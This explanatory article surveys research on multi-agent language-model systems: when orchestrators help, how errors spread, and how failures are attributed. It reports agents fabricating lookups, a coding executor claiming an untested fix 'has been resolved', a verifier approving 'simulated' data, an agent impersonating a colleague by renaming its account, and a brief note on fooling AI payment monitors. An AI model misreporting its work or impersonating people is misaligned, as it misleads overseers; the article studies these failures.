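By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents itself. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that this works best when one agent makes all the changes and the others advise it. For example, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe.

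The reviewer does best when it shares no context with the coder beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 rule about sharing everything. Yan says this is because models reason less well over a long history, and because a fresh reviewer will question instructions the coder took for granted. The coder still needs its own history to decide which reported bugs to fix.

Cognition also tried letting a cheap model call an expensive one for help. The cheap model was poor at detecting when it needed help. A confidently wrong policy is hard to catch for the same reason. The arrangement worked better when both models were strong.

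Devin can now manage copies of itself on large jobs. The managing agents tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little information on, and to write as if the copies had the same information they did. Yan doesn't compare this setup with a single agent, so this is a report of what Cognition found workable rather than a test.

Anthropic has become more cautious about teams of agents. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends starting with one agent and mentions developers who spent months on elaborate teams, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked as well. It reports that a team uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for the same task. It also advises dividing work by the context it needs. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the code's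 design. When Anthropic split one job among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

Verification is an exception, because a checker can test a finished product without knowing how another agent made it. Checkers most often fail by running one or two tests, seeing them pass and declaring success. Anthropic addresses this by explicitly telling the checker to run all the tests.

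An "agent team" has a looser hierarchy, in which each teammate keeps working across many tasks and builds up knowledge of its part, whereas a sub-agent ends after one bounded task. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), agent teams suit long, independent jobs, but teammates may edit the same file or make incompatible changes without detecting the conflict.

That happened in an experiment Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents, with no orchestrator, wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, so no other agent would take it. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. Then the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was effectively one huge task. They all ran into the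 same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an existing compiler. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler handled the rest, chosen at random, so each agent had different bugs to fix. The project cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code that can build a working kernel, though part of the start-up code for ordinary PCs still needs GCC. Yan's warning about agents writing in parallel was right until Carlini found a way to separate the work. His method needed a finished compiler to compare against, and most software projects have no equivalent.

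In Claude Code, agent teams were still experimental and off by default in October 2026. A teammate can be set to plan before it changes anything, but Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the software approves the plan automatically, without the lead agent reviewing it. An approval in the trace therefore doesn't show that the lead agent checked the plan. For users who want to rely less on a model's judgement, Anthropic offers "dynamic workflows", in which a script contains the plan.

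### When does an orchestrator help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the kind of comparison that the two companies' posts lack. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In the first kind, an orchestrator handed out work and checked the results. In the second, the agents debated as equals, and the third combined these two methods. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them. The study tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts and tools the same for a given task.

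| Tasks | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting is hard to divide in this way. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. The multi-agent team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were instantly available, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

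In the web research test, which is the most relevant to Anthropic's system, an orchestrator with sub-agents did no better than one agent. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, far too little for the long searches Anthropic has in mind, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's 90.2% gain. But it does make it more likely that much of that gain came from the extra tokens.

Even here the budgets may not have been equal, although Kim and colleagues describe them as matched. They report that the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as the orchestrated team. The two succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the web result is worse for the team than it looks.

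The paper also proposes a rule of thumb, that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is roughly proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

Here P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The reasoning behind this threshold is sound, because a team has less to gain when the single agent already does well, but the 45% figure is uncertain. The 95% interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The orchestrator also made results worse on command-line work, even though the single agent's success rate there was well under 45%.

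In another test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models. Teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents. Anthropic had used its stronger model as the orchestrator, so the opposite arrangement might be worth trying, though this result comes from a single set of tasks.

The best team size is also unclear. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising with team size, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall. Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed and concluded that with more than three or four agents, each agent has too little of the budget left for reasoning.

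### Does an orchestrator contain errors?

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, from the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They don't mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The 17.2 figure is still odd, because the separate agents never exchanged anything and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them.

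Failure rates give a much smaller effect. Averaged over all the tasks, the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, the separate agents 63.0% and the orchestrated team 53.7%. Dividing each team's rate by the single agent's gives:

- separate agents: 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18
- team with orchestrator: 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01

The agents without an orchestrator failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the team with an orchestrator failed about as often as the single agent. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

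There is better evidence that an orchestrator catches some kinds of mistake. Separate agents overlooked something already established, such as a fact or a relationship, at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator. This is the sort of lost context that worried Yan.

### When safety is nobody's subtask

Clear boundaries stop sub-agents from duplicating work, but they can leave no agent responsible for what the parts do together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with teams of Claude models. In one task, a project manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For comparison, a single agent built the whole program.

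The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. The lowest possible average cost was therefore (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to lower the cost.

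Teams gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for the other two models. In a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from results on a different task.

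Another model read the run transcripts to find out why. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview's teams ran the complete program on real data less often than its single agents did. The teams also noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to leave an emergency to other bystanders.

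Across all five models, the single agent's advantage on sepsis averaged 24.1 points. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced that advantage to 3.9 points. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the agents chose whether to test, and runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. On the recommender, the same adjustment accounted for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

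The team then tried various remedies. The table shows how many points each added to the plain team's safety score, averaged over the models.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. This combination also worked best in a separate test in which Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, with an ethics lead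 instead of a safety lead.

Group chat helped some models and not others. Reviews didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for that safety didn't reliably close it either, which suggests that it matters to name one agent as responsible. Having a safety lead is also close to Yan's original advice, since one agent again looks at the whole program and can change any part of it.

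The scores measure a preference between safety and cost as much as competence. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but each treatment would cost $4,000, so a higher safety score always meant spending more. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because the model makes that choice when it has information about the whole job.

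## Magentic-One: how an error travels through a team of agents

Magentic-One, a team of agents that Microsoft released in 2024, has an orchestrator that reviews every step. Its logs have become a common source for research on how agents fail. In those logs, the orchestrator often detects that the team is stuck, but the mistake that caused the trouble usually goes uncorrected.

### Two ledgers and a counter

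*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an orchestrator that directs four specialised agents. One operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

One test question is which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The orchestrator first writes a *task ledger* that lists the facts it has, the facts to look up (the birthplaces), the facts to work out (the distances) and some educated guesses. It then adds a plan, which might have the browser agent find the birthplaces and the coding agent compare their longitudes.

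Before each order, the orchestrator fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent receive?

A loop or a lack of progress adds one to a counter. When the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator stops giving orders, writes down what may have gone wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and makes a new plan. The other agents clear their contexts. The agents can therefore fix some small errors themselves before the orchestrator replans.

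None of the five questions is about whether the facts in the task ledger are true. If the browser agent reports the wrong birthplace for one president, every later step can go smoothly and the progress ledger will record steady progress, even though the team is heading towards a wrong answer.

The best version answered 38% of the questions in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants on which people score 92%. It ran on 2024 models, so the score is out of date. Performance fell by 31% with a simpler orchestrator that only chose which agent should act next. That orchestrator had no plan and gave no explicit instructions, so the lack of loop detection can't explain the whole drop.

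Fourney and colleagues also had GPT-4o analyse the logs. The most common problem was that agents kept repeating failed actions, such as the same web search. The counter should prevent this repetition. The next most common problem was that agents finished without properly checking the result.

### Where 95 failures began

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs to the earliest error that led to each failure. Of these runs, 29 came from Magentic-One and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of expert agents for each task. The other seven came from a mix of systems.

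An instance of Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record covering where the error entered, how later steps reused it, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and how the agents responded. Each step in the record had to cite a place in the log so that a reader could check it.

The study's main weakness is that no person coded the same runs for comparison. The closest substitute is a set of existing human labels that mark the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude's starting point for the error was within one step of the label in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier starting point isn't necessarily a disagreement, because a plan may contain a false assumption for several steps before an agent acts on it.

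Errors typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Of these errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never happened. In 71 runs, the error first affected what the agents were working from, such as the plan or the list of facts.

The two main systems failed differently. Only 7% of Magentic-One's failures began with a fabrication, compared with 39% of CaptainAgent's. In 20% of CaptainAgent's failures, the manager had given its group of experts the wrong task at the start.

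An error passed through a median of five recorded "hops", or points where an agent reused it, between its origin and the failing output. The number of steps in between varied much more, with a median of 5 in CaptainAgent and 18 in Magentic-One. Magentic-One's orchestrator therefore usually had many opportunities to find the mistake.

### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For instance, one verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

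Contradicting evidence was present in 26 of Magentic-One's 29 failed runs (90%). Wang and colleagues describe this evidence as unused, but the underlying table records only whether it was present. Even if all seven runs in which agents used the evidence were Magentic-One runs, agents did not use it in the other 19.

These figures may make the errors look easier to catch than they were, because contradicting evidence is easier to recognise when the reader already knows the outcome. The study also includes no successful runs, which may contain plenty of contradictory statements too.

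### Why detecting a loop didn't fix it

A problem was flagged in 41% of Magentic-One's failed runs, compared with 31% of the whole sample. The difference comes from the progress ledger, which flags loops. Yet across all 95 runs, no response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Agents usually retried the step or made a new plan.

A loop can be a symptom of a false entry in the task ledger. Suppose the ledger wrongly records that a museum publishes its ticket prices on its own website. The browser agent searches the site three times without success, the ledger flags a loop, and the orchestrator writes a new plan to look through the site's PDF brochures. The false entry is still in the ledger, so the agent soon gets stuck in another loop. *LADDER*'s robots had a similar problem when a camera check detected a failed grasp and the orchestrator repeated the same order.

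The orchestrator is supposed to correct the facts when it makes a new plan, but it first has to work out which fact is wrong. Clearing the agents' contexts may make this harder, because it removes the pages they read but leaves the false entry in the ledger.

Of the Magentic-One runs in the sample, 55% crashed because the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the orchestrator. The surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Some of these teams might have recovered if the run had continued, so Magentic-One probably recovers from errors somewhat more often than the study suggests.

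Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, a healthy run has a probability q of picking up a hidden error. A run with a hidden error has a probability r of recovering and a probability b of failing for good. With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and no recovery (r = 0), about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. Raising r to 0.25 increases this to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a detector that never leads to a repair is of little use, because it leaves r at zero.

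### A test that never happened

One run by HyperAgent, a team of coding agents, shows the process clearly. (Wang and colleagues don't trace any Magentic-One run in this much detail.) The task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in which a slider stopped other controls from responding.

After the planner changed the code, the executor wrote a test that opened an interactive window. The test required someone to move the slider by hand, which nobody did, and its only output was a message about fonts.

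The executor noted that the window needed a person to operate it. But in its report to the planner, it also listed the steps of an interaction, concluded that the problem "has been resolved", and ended with the sentence "The above output is just an example".

The planner thanked the executor for running the test, stated that the solution had passed and ended the task. But no test had taken place, and the planner's own input contained evidence of this. The fix may have been correct, but HyperAgent had no grounds for treating it as tested.

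A better rule would be for the planner to accept a claim of "tested" only when it can read a record of the test. Here, that record would have contained a message about fonts but no slider movements.

### MAST: fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the most widely used classification of such failures, with 14 types in three categories. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and appear to be from an early version of MAST, based on just over 200 logs.

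| Category | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 41.8% | Disobeying the task or the role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, missing the conditions for stopping |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Resetting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning |
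| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking incorrectly |

The later version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* developed the categories from 150 logs and provides more than 1,600 labelled logs from seven systems. Three human annotators agreed closely on the labels, but according to Wang and colleagues, this agreement was measured on only 15 logs, and a language model labelled the large set.

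MAST is more useful for counting failures than for deciding what to fix. Wang and colleagues found "checking incorrectly" in 44 of their runs. The failure began with a wrong decision in 16 of those runs, a fabrication in another 16, a garbled handover between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a faulty task description in 2. A checker would have to look up a claim's source to catch a fabrication, and reread the user's request to catch a garbled handover.

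The categories also assume that the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends them to agents with different owners and private information, and finds that some types of failure, such as losing the shared conversation history, no longer occur.

### How much depends on the first answer?

If errors enter early, the first agent in a chain should matter most. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this with a planner, an executor and a critic on 673 multiple-choice questions. The planner's "plan" was a first answer, which the executor saw in its prompt when it answered the same question. The critic then reviewed the result.

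Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. On a set of exam questions, the first answer was wrong 7% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and 40% with GPT-4o. But the paper doesn't statistically compare the planner's error rate with other possible predictors. Its rule for assigning blame also favours this conclusion, because the planner gets the blame whenever all three agents are wrong, even if the executor could easily have corrected the answer.

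Later agents often corrected a wrong first answer. GPT-4o started 526 runs on the exam questions and got the first answer wrong in 213 of them. The 526 runs ended with about 84 wrong answers, so the later agents must have corrected at least 129 of the 213, or 61%. In half of the runs, the later agents were stronger models.

Barrak also reports large gains from a structured handover, in which the software validates each agent's output and passes it on in a fixed format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61% to 98%. But in the structured version, the planner's first answers were already 96% correct, compared with 54% when Claude answered alone. The planner hadn't yet received anything from another agent, so most of the gain must have come from something other than the handover, perhaps a clearer prompt or answer format.

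### How far a fault spreads

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) deliberately inserted faults as Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of sums in which each stage needed the previous stage's result. They then repeated the test with the same sums presented as a loan application that passed through four company roles. They ran each type of fault 30 times in each version.

| Fault | Correct final result, plain sums | Correct final result, loan version |
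|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed, the model could do the sum itself. The three faults at the bottom of the table were less obvious. Retrying didn't help, because the faults persisted, and the retries delayed detection.

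The team also measured the *cascade radius*, the number of later stages that a fault corrupts. Averaged over every fault except tool failures, it rose from 0.93 in a chain of three stages to 4.67 in a chain of seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is partly built into the test. In a chain of sums, a wrong number makes every later result wrong unless an agent corrects it, so a longer chain has more results to corrupt. The contrast between visible and hidden faults is more informative, and it was similar for two other Claude models.

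Errors in text can shrink as agents revise it, unlike errors in a chain of sums. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), language models revised each other's answers on ten subjects. Over three agents, the average score for unsupported or false content fell by about a third, from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because each revision removed a few true claims along with the doubtful ones.

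### REPA: predicting the spread

Whether an error grows or shrinks depends on how each agent responds to it and on which agents read which outputs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines both factors in a model called REPA.

REPA first runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another language model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. REPA then estimates each agent's response from many such pairs of runs. An agent with a response of 0.5 passes on half of the change in its input, and one with a response above 1 magnifies the change.

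The predicted change in the final answer, ŷ, is then:

ŷ = C (I + W + W² + … + W^L) M B z

Reading from right to left:

- z is the size of the change where the error enters;
- B sends it to the right agent;
- M applies each agent's response to its own input;
- W carries a change from one agent's output to the next agent's output, so W² covers paths with two connections, and so on up to L, the longest path;
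- I, the identity matrix, covers the case with no further connection;
- C picks out the final answer.

Every letter except z and ŷ stands for a matrix, because there are several agents and REPA tracks several kinds of error. With one kind of error and a short chain, the calculation reduces to ordinary multiplication.

In a hypothetical example, a browser agent reports to an analyst agent, which reports to a writer agent. A wrong date on a web page changes the browser agent's input by 0.5. The browser agent's response is 0.8, so its report changes by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. That report has a weight of 0.9 in the analyst's input, and the analyst's response is 0.5, so the analyst's notes change by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. The writer relies entirely on those notes, which gives them a weight of 1, and its response is also 0.5, so the final answer changes by 0.18 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.09.

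Now suppose the writer also reads the browser agent's report, with a weight of 0.5, as a check on the analyst. This adds a direct path that contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. The total change rises from 0.09 to 0.19 because the extra report contains the same wrong date. The connection would help against the analyst's mistakes, but it increases the effect of the browser agent's mistakes.

In tests with three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team, REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, where 1 would mean that REPA had put every set-up in the right order. A regression that predicted the spread directly scored 0.47. REPA is therefore good at identifying which set-ups are most sensitive to an inserted error, but it doesn't predict how often a team will give wrong answers.

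The formula also simplifies how agents combine information. In a vote among three agents, one wrong vote usually doesn't change the result, but two do. A linear formula can't reproduce this threshold, because it gives each vote a fixed share of the influence.

REPA can also help decide where to intervene. It takes the drop in quality at each agent and subtracts the part attributed to earlier agents. If a writer's score falls by 0.5 and the analyst's notes account for 0.4, the remaining 0.1 is attributed to the writer. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the agent with the largest remaining drop. Accuracy was an average of 19 points higher than for a team with no retrieval, and the team used 16% more tokens. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right agent from the benefit of having documents at all.

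### What makes a cascade more likely

One risk factor is having only one route for information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, whose results Wang and colleagues cite, corrupted messages between agents in 29,000 runs. Teams whose agents communicated as equals still completed 53% of their tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3% because the correct information had no other way to arrive. This is a serious weakness for systems built around an orchestrator, although Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator reduces some kinds of omission.

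Errors also spread more easily when they look plausible. Wang and colleagues cite tests by Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. This fits the pattern in *OrchestraBench*.

Slow feedback is another risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that agents are well suited to software work because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In long-term planning there may be nothing to check a plan against, so early errors build up.

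One error may also make the next more likely. The coding agent SWE-agent's attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and later ones.

### Which defences reached the errors

Wang and colleagues had Claude judge which defences could have detected and reached each of the 95 errors.

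| Defence | Share of runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent model that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Goal and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking a belief against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| Rule for stopping when stuck | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

These are judgements from the logs, as nobody reran the agents with the defences in place. The top figure is probably optimistic because it assumes that the independent model would act on the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on.

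Recording the source of each claim applied to fewer errors, but it was the most direct defence in 20 runs, more than any other defence. In most of those runs the error was a fabrication, which software could have rejected by refusing to store any claim without a source.

Restoring the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it did to other systems. In a separate run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a link. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring that agent would not have changed the account name back.

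The defences these systems used did worse. Magentic-One's loop detection led to new plans that kept the old mistake, and retrying in *OrchestraBench* reproduced the hidden faults. But later agents corrected many wrong answers in Barrak's tests, and retrieved documents raised accuracy in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Documents add new evidence, which another attempt by the same agent usually doesn't.

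A second opinion is also less useful if it relies on the same evidence. Zanolini, whose work Wang and colleagues cite, studied AI monitors that approve payments and found that every reliable way of fooling them exploited a source they shared. Requiring independent sources to agree blocked 0.9% of legitimate payments, while the best equally safe rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. In HyperAgent, a second model might also have accepted the test if it had read only the executor's report, so it would have needed to see the test's output.

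## Who&When: finding which component caused a failure

Repairing a failed system starts with failure attribution, which here means reading the trace of a failed run to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the question about presidents' birthplaces. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu as the cities farthest apart, but a later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. The misreading is the decisive step, although the failure only became visible when the final answer repeated it.

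Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition and released Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs for testing it. Take a failed run τ and replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one. Everything before step t stays the same, and the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ′, and let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Then:

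Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

A step with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. If there are several, the earliest one is the answer. The people who labelled the logs had to judge what would have happened in the corrected versions, because nobody ran them.

### How people labelled the logs

Who&When contains 126 runs from CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One. Three experts divided up the logs and recorded which agent and step caused each failure, and why. They also marked the labels they were unsure about, which were 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed these until all three agreed, and then each checked another expert's labels for consistent standards. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

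Each log started with a single annotator, so the study measured disagreement only on the doubtful cases. Later studies had several people label the same runs independently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures. Agreement between its annotators was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 on the step for runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Even a very good method would therefore often disagree with the label on long runs.

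The Who&When labels also have no category for failures outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of all 58 Magentic-One runs and found that 26 ended in a content-filter crash, yet for most of these runs the labeled cause is an agent other than the orchestrator.

### The 2025 baseline

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the errors. In "all at once", GPT-4o read the whole log. In "step by step", it read one more step at a time until it reported a mistake. In "binary search", it picked the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake, then repeated the process on that half. The table shows the results when GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the original question.

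| Method | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Seeing the whole log helped GPT-4o name the agent at fault, but it didn't make GPT-4o good at finding the faulty step. On the short CaptainAgent runs, all three methods were worse than guessing at finding that step. The paper's headline accuracy figures are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer. The first figure comes from the all-at-once method and the second from the step-by-step method, so no single method achieved both.

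### The best results of 2026

Two methods from October 2026 did far better by following information through the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, which works backwards from the final answer to the steps that answer relied on. It then goes through those steps in order, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also checks for loops separately and compares up to four candidates.

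DeFA (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also maps which steps used which information. In one run, step 12 retrieved a table of films, step 16 compared it with another ranking but left out *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 gave a count of five instead of six. The table from step 12 included the film, so DeFA correctly traced the error to step 16.

The next table combines both parts of Who&When, weighted by the number of runs.

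| Method | Model | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, 2025 | GPT-4o | 51.9% | 10.4% |
| All at once, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

EMFA used the same model as the 2025 baseline, so its gain came from the method. Some of the gain may come from matching the annotators' conventions, because EMFA includes rules for cases such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out. DeFA has the best overall result, but it picked the wrong step in nearly half the runs. Its choice was within three steps of the labeled step 71.7% of the time.

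Stronger models can also do well without such a method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted several models directly, apparently on about half of the logs. Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One runs, and Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39.3%. The step result is higher than EMFA's 32.8% on Magentic-One, but with so few logs the difference could be due to chance.

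### When a high score means little

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, where the causes are known because the benchmark's developers created the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in each step, and it found the inserted error 90.9% of the time. On TraceElephant's natural failures, the same method found the right step only 27.1% of the time.

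Xu and Gao (2026) offer an explanation in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In the runs of two systems in Who&When Pro, a classifier that judged each step only by that step's reasoning, without checking it against the rest of the run, picked the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time. For one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

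Models trained on that system's labels learned this shortcut. They scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most nine points. RecordRoute's classifier resembles Xu and Gao's, so similar clues probably contributed to its 90.9% score.

A convincing explanation is also weak evidence that a model has found the cause. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), a test with failures involving images as well as text, the best system scored 84.9 out of 100 for how well the evidence supported its explanation of how the error spread, but only 2.9 for identifying the links from one event to the next.

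### Why some failures have no single cause

Better models won't remove all of the difficulty, because the question of which step caused a failure sometimes has no single answer. Suppose a browser agent reports a wrong birthplace at step 3 and a coding agent makes an arithmetic mistake at step 9, and either error would spoil the result. In their definition, Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps become correct after a repair, which makes step 3 decisive. But if the coding agent would still make its mistake, correcting either step alone doesn't save the run, so neither is decisive.

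A language model can also respond differently to the same text, so correcting a step changes the chance of success instead of guaranteeing it. If correcting step 3 raises that chance from 20% to 60%, someone has to decide whether the increase is large enough to call the step decisive, and one log isn't enough to estimate either percentage.

Blame also depends on what each component was supposed to catch. Suppose an agent invents a fact and a verifier later approves it. Under Who&When's rule, the invention is the decisive error because it is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Under TraceElephant's rule, the verifier is at fault because the system could still have recovered until that approval. Both answers are reasonable, but the first points to fixing the agent and the second to fixing the verifier.

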